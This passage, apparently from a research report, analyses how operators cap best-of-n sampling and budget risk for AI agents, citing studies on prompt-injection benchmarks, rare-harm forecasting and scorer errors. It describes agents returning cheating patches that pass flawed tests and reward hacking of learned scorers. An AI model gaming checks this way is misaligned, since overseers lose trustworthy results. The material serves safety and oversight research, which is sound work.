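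In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) use a running record of the harm an agent has done to decide when to stop it. They set the stopping rule on past runs using conformal risk control, a statistical method that bounds the average harm on a future run. They tested it by replaying runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Showing the harm scorer only the records that link private data to outgoing actions roughly halved its input at intermediate budgets, and let the agent complete more tasks than showing it the whole history. Random records of the same total size gave similar gains, so the improvement may come from the shorter input alone.

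The guarantee requires past and future runs to be statistically interchangeable. If operators set the stopping rule on calibration runs that use single draws and then deploy the agent with best-of-16 at every step, the new runs come from a different distribution, and the bound no longer applies. They would have to collect the calibration runs with the same selection settings they plan to use.

The account may also have to cover more than one agent. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, considers fleets of agents that move money, delete data or deploy code. Even if each action passes its own check, the fleet can take on far too much risk, for example when the same event triggers many agents at once. In a controlled study, such checks let fleets exceed a customer's risk limit by up to 48 times. A shared account that charged each action for its irreversible loss kept every correctly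 charged run within the limit.

Mohammadi regards setting the right price as the main unsolved problem, because actions differ widely, their losses are correlated, and an agent may misstate what an action will do. Divergence is easier to measure, since the software that runs the agent can count the candidates itself. But best-of-4 uses the same amount of a divergence budget whether the agent is choosing a file name or a bank transfer, so possible harm would have to be tracked separately.

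## What is lost when the limits are set low

A ratio cap limits good outputs as much as bad ones. If 1% of an agent's attempts at a task succeed, no selection rule with a cap of 4 can succeed more than 4% of the time. On a task that the model nearly always gets right, the same cap barely lowers the success rate.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker finds a success whenever there is one. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the system succeeds with probability

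1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same expression gave the highest chance of returning a bad output, with the rate of bad outputs in place of p.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

Stopping at 4 independent attempts instead of 64 lowers the chance of at least one success by about 6 percentage points when each attempt succeeds 50% of the time, 78 points at 5%, and 6 points at 0.1%. The loss is largest when the success rate per attempt is about 4.5%.

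A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it is a poor guide to p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, on any particular task. An agent that scores 50% might succeed half the time on every task, in which case at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Or it might always solve half the tasks and never the rest, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

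According to *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the open model GLM-4.7-Flash correctly answers 27% of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, with one attempt. With eight attempts, it gets at least one right answer on 59% of them. If every question had a 27% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt, the figure would be 92%. This means many questions must have a much lower chance.

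An operator can estimate this curve from a few recorded runs. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which describes a family of web-browsing agents, uses five runs per task and calculates how often a random subset of them would contain a success. If two of the five succeeded, seven of the ten possible pairs include a success, so two attempts would work about 70% of the time. The method can't estimate the success rate for more attempts than were recorded. A task with a 5% success rate fails all five runs 77% of the time, and in those cases the runs can't distinguish it from an impossible task.

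### Why a better selection rule does not help

A better rule for choosing among candidates can't make up for having too few of them. Sriraman and Block prove this for any method that only draws outputs from the reference policy and scores them. They compare such methods with a target policy that makes no output more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. For any M of at least 2, there are tasks on which every such method needs on the order of M draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come close to the target's win rate, even if the scorer is perfect.

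For example, suppose 1% of a model's outputs are good and the rest are equally mediocre. A target policy that always returns a good output makes good outputs 100 times as likely as the model does, and it beats a fresh draw from the model 99.5% of the time, counting ties as half. With sixteen candidates and a perfect scorer, a system finds a good output only 15% of the time, and its win rate is 57%. It needs about 230 candidates to come within five percentage points of the target policy's win rate.

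The result describes the worst case. If many of the model's outputs are nearly as good as the best, a few draws will get close to the target regardless of the target's ratio.

### Measured gains

The best-known evidence comes from older models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

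These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. A deployed agent doesn't have those tests, so 56% is the most it could solve by selecting among its attempts. Some of the gain may also come from luck with the tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch, although their results were similar without those problems. In the programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On such problems, extra attempts are partly a search for whatever output the tests accept.

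More recent agents still gain from extra candidates. In the simulated rehearsals with GPT-5.4 described earlier, four rehearsals gave about three-quarters of the gain that sixteen gave on one benchmark, and a little over half on AppWorld. The quality of the rehearsals mattered as much as their number. On the first benchmark, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* reports 72% success with four rehearsals when the system had a Python tool, the same rate it reached with sixteen when it had no tool.

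Developers also report gains from their own parallel modes. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it sampled for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, describes an "ultra" setting that coordinates four agents by default.

| System | Parallel setup | Benchmark | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several separate attempts, best one kept | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% |
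| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four coordinated agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four coordinated agents | BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four coordinated agents | SEC-Bench Pro (software security) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The setups removed between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the failures. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, so the gain there is about three tasks. The agents in OpenAI's setup divide the work and combine their results, so OpenAI's figures do not measure what picking the best of four separate attempts would add.

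### Which tasks lose most

A low sample count loses the most on tasks that the model seldom solves but a program can check reliably, such as writing a proof in a formal language or making code run faster. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such tasks. They ran about 100 independent Qwen3.8-27B agents on each and gave every agent 12 hours and a scorer it could call at any time. The best of 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 agents brought, so a cap of 20 would have lost the rest.

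A model gains little from repeated runs when they all score about the same. Wang and colleagues found this with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores were high but varied little between runs.

A low cap on attempts loses little on easy tasks because models already solve most of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 642 coding tasks with three agent programs. The models resolved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the tasks, so even unlimited attempts with a perfect checker could add only two to four points. As models improve, a low cap loses less on any fixed set of tasks, although operators tend to move on to harder work.

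A low limit also sacrifices nothing on tasks far beyond a model's ability. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the older Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, and none of the models solved any problem.

The remaining case is a task on which the system can't tell a good answer from a bad one. On hard maths problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. When they used majority vote or a reward model to choose the final answer, they could raise accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range, so a cap of 100 attempts would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

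Agents also have difficulty picking the right answer from several attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) drew on seven existing benchmarks covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one was right by about half. The agents then chose among their attempts by judging each one, comparing them in pairs or taking a majority vote. None of these methods picked a right answer as often as one was available, and some results got worse with more attempts. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the models' attempts than the models themselves were.

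A similar caution applies to *MolmoWeb*, in which making four attempts raised the score on a benchmark of web tasks by more than 20 points. The same language model chose the best run and judged whether it had succeeded, so its mistakes could only make the gain look larger.

The tasks that lose most from a low cap are also the ones where a flawed check does the most damage. On the invented coding agent's hard task, where half of the passing patches are cheats, raising the limit from 4 attempts to 64 increases the chance of returning a cheat from 2% to 24%.

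### When a low sample count is the more dangerous setting

Drawing fewer candidates also gives the system fewer chances to find a safe one. In the robot study described earlier, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 with an accurate verifier cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%.

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose 10% of an agent's candidate actions are unsafe, and a safety filter blocks 90% of those and passes every safe one. The agent must act, so it takes a blocked candidate if none pass. The table gives the chance of an unsafe action under two ways of choosing among the candidates that pass. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the unsafe actions that pass the filter always have the highest task score.

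| Candidates | Random choice among those that pass | Highest task score among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 64 | 1.1% | 47% |

In both columns, the risk is much higher with one candidate than with two. When the agent chooses at random, adding candidates never increases the risk. When it ranks them by task score, the risk starts to rise after two candidates, and with eleven or more it is higher than with no selection.

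Even a strict ratio cap or divergence budget allows such a filter, but a sample count of one rules it out. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass makes no action more than 1.1 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is at most 0.09 nats.

The case for more candidates is weaker if the agent is allowed to do nothing. With one candidate and the option to stop, the agent in the example acts unsafely 1% of the time and stops 9% of the time. A low sample count then means the agent completes less work, but it makes the agent less safe only if stopping is itself harmful, as it might be for a robot in the middle of handing something to a person.

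The filter must also be accurate, and learned filters often aren't. Khattar and colleagues cite work by Bakshi and Bose (2026) in which planning with rewards learned from human preferences reduced the true return by up to 76%, and best-of-n selection sometimes did worse than taking a single action. The robot result comes from a simulator, where the verifier could be built to be exactly right.

### Users and rivals who draw more

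An operator's cap does not bind anyone else. A user can resubmit a request, and a developer using the model's API can draw as many candidates as their budget allows. Some providers sell the extra computation directly. OpenAI, for example, offers ultra to paying subscribers and gives developers a way to build similar setups.

Rivals can also use extra attempts to close the gap with a stronger model. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The benchmark's tests were used to select among the DeepSeek attempts, which inflates that model's result.

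Wang and colleagues found something similar with current models. They let groups of ten Qwen agents share notes on a forum, ran several groups at once and kept the best result. At equal cost, the groups beat five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. On one, which involved writing a machine-checked mathematical proof, eight groups scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the five Sol runs.

A company that restricts search on its strongest model could therefore lose some customers to a weaker model that searches without limits, mainly for work with a reliable automatic check. Attackers often have such a check, since they can test whether an exploit works, and they have no reason to respect a cap. The risk of losing customers is probably smaller for everyday work, because the commercial parallel modes added only two to five points.

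### Search that moves out of sight

Developers who can't draw more candidates can let each one run longer, but the results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that most agents improved at first when made to continue, then levelled off or got worse. Wang and colleagues doubled the session from 6 to 12 hours on one machine-learning task, and the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.9% with a two-hour limit to 33.7% with a six-hour limit.

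On 8 of the 12 tasks, one team of ten agents scored higher on average than the best of ten independent agents. If operators count each team as one candidate, ten teams make n = 10. But each member can call the scorer throughout the session, and the team's result is the best submission by any member, so much of the selection happens within the team before operators count candidates. The limits then bound misbehavior as a multiple of the team's own rate, which operators would have to measure separately.

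Of the substitutes for run-time search, training worries critics of run-time limits most. The methods described earlier can build the effect of best-of-n into the model's weights, so that the system draws one candidate and records a sample count of 1. Sriraman and Block's lower bound on draws does not prevent this, because the developer draws the samples during training. A KL budget does not prevent it either, and at the same divergence training can make a rare output, good or bad, far more likely than best-of-n could.

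Selection at run time is also easier to inspect than changes made by training. Operators can log the candidates, see which ones the system rejected and switch the selection off. After training, they must compare the new model with its predecessor to find out what changed, and the change can also affect requests that nobody scored.

It is less clear that run-time caps cause more training. The argument rests on incentives, and developers already have strong reasons to train. Best-of-16 requires fifteen extra draws on every request, whereas training is a large one-time expense. Developers also combine the two. Sriraman and Block note that current reinforcement learning depends on drawing many outputs in parallel to estimate rewards, and OpenAI sells a parallel mode on top of a heavily trained model. If the two are complements, a run-time cap removes one source of optimization pressure without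 necessarily increasing the other. If they are substitutes, a low sample count is reassuring only when the developer also reports how far training has moved the model.

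## How to choose the settings

An operator can choose a sample count by calibration on labels, error balancing or risk budgeting. Calibration measures true quality on a small labelled set, and it protects average quality. Error balancing weighs the scorer's mistakes against the good answers that a short search would miss, and it protects the win rate. Risk budgeting divides a tolerable rate of harm by the model's own rate, and it protects against rare harms. Because the methods protect different things, they often give different sample counts for the same system.

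### Calibrating with trusted labels

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the turning point in true quality, needs a batch of outputs that each have a proxy score and a trusted quality score. The trusted scores can come from people or from a stronger model that costs too much to run on every candidate. The operator collects them once and then follows these steps.

1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and give each one both scores.
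2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile among the outputs for the same prompt.
3. Pick a trial value of n and use the labels to estimate whether a slightly larger n would raise or lower average quality.
4. Adjust n until the estimated change is zero, then round to a whole number.

The third step relies on the best-of-n density, n × uⁿ⁻¹. A small increase in n changes the density at percentile u in proportion to (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹, which is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. With n = 6 the dividing line is the 85th percentile, so a larger n takes probability from outputs below that line and gives it to outputs above. If q(u) is the true quality at percentile u, the best n satisfies

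∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

For the toy scorer, average quality rises by 0.040 per extra candidate at n = 3 and falls by 0.010 per extra candidate at n = 10. The change is zero at n = 5.93, so HedgeTune recovers the known peak of 6. For Best-of-Poisson, the same steps give a rate μ of about 5.7, or 6.7 candidates on average.

For soft best-of-n, the operator fixes n and solves for the temperature by simulating many batches of n candidates. In each batch, the operator calculates the covariance between percentile and true quality, weighting each candidate by its chance of selection. At the best temperature, the covariance averages zero across batches. Khalaf and colleagues found this version numerically unstable, and their theorem about a single peak does not cover it.

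Finding the exact best n matters little in the toy case, because any n from 4 to 9 gives an average quality within 0.02 of the peak. It matters much more that the labels reveal the flaw in the top 5% of outputs. Twenty outputs chosen at random have a 36% chance of including none of these, and the operator would then conclude that more candidates always help. A better plan is to score 1,000 outputs automatically, label 30 from the top tenth and 30 from the rest, and weight each label by the share of outputs it represents. About 15 of the 60 labels then fall in the flawed region, compared with about three if all 60 are chosen at random.

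Calibration can also go wrong if the operator pools raw scores from many prompts, because the top percentiles may then hold answers to the prompts that the scorer marks generously. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in their experiment with the built-in flaw to keep the scores comparable. A stronger model that supplies the trusted scores may also have some of the same faults as the scorer, which calibration can't detect.

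The solution can even be the worst setting, since the change in quality is also zero at a low point. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' runs with scorers trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons with noisy labels, true quality stayed flat or fell at first, then rose suddenly at high sample counts. Operators should therefore compare the estimated quality at the solution with the estimates for one candidate and for the largest number they can run.

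### Balancing the scorer's errors against missed answers

Sriraman and Block limit how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall short of a target policy's. With constants and logarithms dropped, the shortfall is at most about

n × e + χ²/n,

where e is the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the scorer orders wrongly and χ² is the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The first term is the harm from the scorer's mistakes, which grows with n. The second is the loss from good answers that the system never draws, which shrinks as n grows. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at n = √(χ²/e).

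To use the formula, an operator would:

1. Ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of ordinary outputs, and record how often the scorer disagrees with them.
2. Decide which target to match, and calculate its divergence.
3. Take the square root of the divergence divided by the error rate.

With e = 0.01 and χ² = 4, the answer is 20 candidates. A target that draws only from the best fraction g of the model's outputs has a divergence of 1/g − 1, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to drawing only from the best fifth.

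| Share of outputs that are good enough | χ² of the target | n if e = 1% | n if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 44 | 19 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 44 |

These are rough starting points. In the example, each term is 0.2 at n = 20, so the win rate could fall 0.4 short of the target's. An ordinary draw already has a win rate of 0.5, so this guarantees almost nothing. The logarithms multiply both terms equally, which leaves the best n unchanged but pushes the limit on the shortfall above 1. The constants do change the best n. For example, the tightest version of the second term is about a quarter as large, and using it would halve the best n to 10.

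The choice of target matters as much. The toy scorer ranks 5% of pairs in the wrong order. An operator who aims to match the best fifth of outputs would draw 9 candidates, and one who aims for the best tenth would draw 13. Average quality is 0.70 with 9 candidates and 0.66 with 13, compared with a peak of 0.72 with 6.

Measuring e is also difficult. The reward model in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue experiment picked the preferred response in 71% of test pairs, which would make e as high as 0.29 and n about 4 for the same target. But people disagree with one another about such pairs, so part of the 29% reflects their disagreement rather than scorer error. A single error rate also doesn't show which outputs the scorer misjudges. If they are mostly weak outputs, which best-of-n rarely returns, the formula is too cautious.

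The formula can also set the ratio cap M of a quantilizer, since Sriraman and Block's bound for quantilizers has the same two terms, with M in place of n. The operator can then draw as many candidates as the budget allows, though M still needs tuning.

### Dividing a risk budget

Best-of-n returns a harmful output at most n times as often as the reference policy does. An operator who tolerates a harm in 1% of tasks, and knows that the reference policy causes it in at most 0.1%, can therefore set n as high as 10.

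1. Define the harm precisely enough for a program or reviewer to recognise it, and set the highest tolerable rate per task.
2. Run the model many times without selection, on tasks and settings like those in deployment, and count the harms.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the model's rate from that count.
4. Divide the tolerable rate by the upper limit, and round down.

The third step is necessary because a clean record does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that m independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so after m clean runs an operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/m. With 3,000 clean runs, this upper bound is 0.1%, which gives the cap of 10 in the example. If one of those runs had caused the harm, the bound would be 0.16% and the cap would be 6.

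The cost of this evidence rises quickly as the tolerance falls.

| Tolerable rate per task | Clean runs needed for a cap of 4 | Clean runs needed for a cap of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,200,000 | 4,800,000 |

A cap of 10 permits best-of-10, a quantilizer with M = 10, or soft best-of-n at a temperature of at least 0.43 when scores lie between 0 and 1. A KL budget is a poor substitute. To guarantee that a harm with a rate of 0.1% stays below 1%, the budget could be at most 0.014 nats, but even best-of-2 can use 0.19 nats.

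If the reviewers catch only half of the harms, 3,000 apparently clean runs show only that the rate is below 0.2%, and the cap falls to 5. The limit also applies to the average over tasks, so a rate of 0.1% might mean that every task carries a small risk, or that one task in a thousand always goes wrong. Either way, the average rises by at most a factor of n, provided the mix of tasks in deployment matches that in testing.

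### Estimating rates too low to count

A few thousand test runs aren't enough for a service that handles a million tasks a day. Tolerating a 1% rate of harmful outcomes would mean accepting up to 10,000 of them daily, and the table shows what it would take to verify a much lower rate directly. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare behaviour from smaller samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test set. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the highest probability rises and its negative logarithm shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative logarithm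 has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters of its earlier value. Continuing the pattern gives 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes for such requests, 34% of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is large for setting a cap, since an operator who calculated a cap of 10 might need a cap of 1. They used Claude models from 2024, tested forecasts for at most a thousand times more prompts than the test set, and assumed that future prompts resemble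 past ones, which would not hold if users adapted their requests to the model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. They make a copy of the model more likely to misbehave by shifting its internal activity in a chosen direction, then sample from the copy. To correct for the shift, they weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful, and the copy is 2,000 times more likely than the original to write each of those, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the copy would contain about 100 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

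The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires the probabilities that both models assign to each answer, so it suits developers and users of open models better than customers of a commercial service.

Angell and colleagues show that testing only one answer per prompt can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get past safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its occasional mistakes would inflate the larger figures. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it would flag at least one answer for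 about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

Outsiders need a method that works without the model's probabilities. *RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), splits a rare event into a series of increasingly severe stages and estimates the chance of moving from each stage to the next. If each of five stages had a 10% chance, the event's rate would be one in 100,000, but no single estimate would involve a chance below 10%. In tests of severe resource consumption on ten open models and two frontier models, the estimates varied substantially across models and prompt sets.

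Test prompts should also resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes conversations from earlier deployments, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and audits the results. Developers can then publish expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates observed afterwards. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that OpenAI's version of this simulation becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer. The method can therefore supply the reference rate for fairly common harms, but not for one-in-a-million disasters.

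### When the answers change or conflict

Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another. However, they could use estimates for many prompts to predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

Difficult tasks can need more candidates for quality but fewer for safety. In the error-balancing table, a task with 1% good outputs needs ten times as many candidates as one with 50%. But extra candidates also make the system more likely to return a cheat on the difficult task, as in the retry loops described earlier. A single setting for both tasks will be too low to meet the quality target on one and may be too high for safety. Operators can set separate limits for a few types of task, or use a rule such as Best-of-Tails that adjusts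 the level of caution for each prompt.

The best setting also changes when the system does. In the earlier toy example, the best sample count fell from six to one after three rounds of training on the same scorer. Retraining the scorer can also move the peak, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Khalaf and colleagues saw the rise and fall in quality more clearly when the scorer had less training data. They suggest that with more data its errors may appear sooner, so quality declines from the first extra candidate. Operators should repeat the calibration whenever they change the model, the scorer, the prompt template or the reasoning effort. Between calibrations, they can track the highest elicitation probability on live requests, as Jones and colleagues suggest, which would show risk rising before a failure occurs.

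When the methods disagree, the risk cap should set the maximum, and the other methods should be used to choose a value within it. Suppose an operator of the toy system has 1,000 clean runs and tolerates a harm rate of 1%. The upper limit on the model's harm rate is 0.3%, so the cap is 3 candidates, even though calibration recommends 6 and error balancing 9. Best-of-3 stays within the cap but lowers average quality from 0.72 to 0.68.

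A quantilizer avoids this loss in the toy case. With M = 3 it has the same ratio cap as best-of-3, but its average quality approaches 0.76 as the number of candidates grows, which is higher than best-of-n achieves at any setting. The extra draws take more compute, but the operator doesn't have to accept more risk. If the division gives a cap below 1, no selection setting is acceptable, because the model alone may already exceed the tolerable rate.

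### A better scorer or fewer candidates

Lowering n limits the damage from a bad scorer, while improving the scorer makes a larger n worthwhile. In the error-balancing formula, cutting the scorer's error to a quarter of its original size doubles the best n and halves the shortfall. But the risk cap stays the same, because it holds for any scorer.

One way to improve a scorer without new quality labels is to make it *pessimistic*, so that it marks down outputs it judges less reliably. Yu and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. The strength of the penalty mattered, as these results on the GSM8K maths problems show.

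| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

At a weight of 0.8, drawing far too many candidates lowers accuracy by about one percentage point instead of nearly eight. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with more candidates, but in these figures it still declines slightly from its peak.

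The penalty is the prediction error of a small network, but making that network more accurate did not improve the penalty. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features more closely, but with them accuracy at 512 candidates was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simplified networks. Yu and colleagues explain that a network can become good enough to predict the features of unusual answers too, so it no longer detects them. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also worked much less well, reaching at most 74.9% at 512 candidates.

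The penalty may partly reward correct formatting. In one of the paper's examples, it demoted a wrong answer that ignored the required format and promoted a correct answer that followed it. This helps on a benchmark with a fixed format, but elsewhere it could count against a better answer that is unusual.

Whether to repair the scorer or reduce n depends on the task. On GSM8K, the combined score at 512 candidates beat the reward model at its best sample count, so the repair helped more than tuning n. On BigBench-Hard, whose questions differ most from those used to train the penalty, the reward model at its best sample count did much better, so lowering n would have been better than relying on the partial repair. Operators must also choose a weight for the penalty, and the labelled answers they need for that would also let them calibrate n.

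Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained scorers. The system can give each candidate the lowest of their scores, so a bad output scores high only if every scorer overrates it. Suppose two scorers each overrate 5% of outputs, as in the toy case, and their errors are independent. Both would overrate only 0.25% of outputs, and quality would peak at about 28 candidates instead of 6. If the scorers overrate the same outputs, the ensemble doesn't help.

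Real ensembles fall between these extremes. Khalaf and colleagues list them among remedies with varying success and note that such methods need more computation or extra estimates. One study they cite, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

When operators discover a flaw in a running system, lowering n is a better first response than improving the scorer. It takes effect immediately and also limits the effect of flaws that nobody has found. Improving the scorer is worth the effort when a lower n would lose many good answers, as on tasks that the model rarely solves.

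### Applying the methods to agents

None of these methods has a tested rule for agents. Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on single responses, and Sriraman and Block's analysis covers one selection for a fixed prompt. An operator can treat a complete run as one candidate and apply the same steps, but each piece of evidence takes more work to collect. For example, a project maintainer may have to review a patch to produce a trusted label. Deployment is also hardest to simulate for agents that use tools, because the simulation may have to recreate files, accounts and other outside conditions that changed during the original task.

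The count must also cover all the selection in a task. An operator with a risk cap of 16 can't apply best-of-16 at every step and would have to divide the cap between steps, using the accounting described earlier. A commercial mode that runs several agents in parallel also uses part of the cap.

The nearest evidence, from Khattar and colleagues' simulated robots, is a reason not to copy a setting from another system. When the robots chose at random with odds favouring higher scores, the best strength of that preference, where 0 means a purely random choice, was 16 for one verifier fault, 8 for another and 2 for the third. A strength of 0.5 lost most of the benefit under the two faults that affected how the simulated arm responded.

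An operator can repeat the robot experiment on a simulated copy of the agent's own tasks, trying several sample counts and recording successes and violations separately. To reliably detect a true drop in safe completion from 82% to 70%, the operator would need about 200 runs at each setting, four times as many as Khattar and colleagues had.
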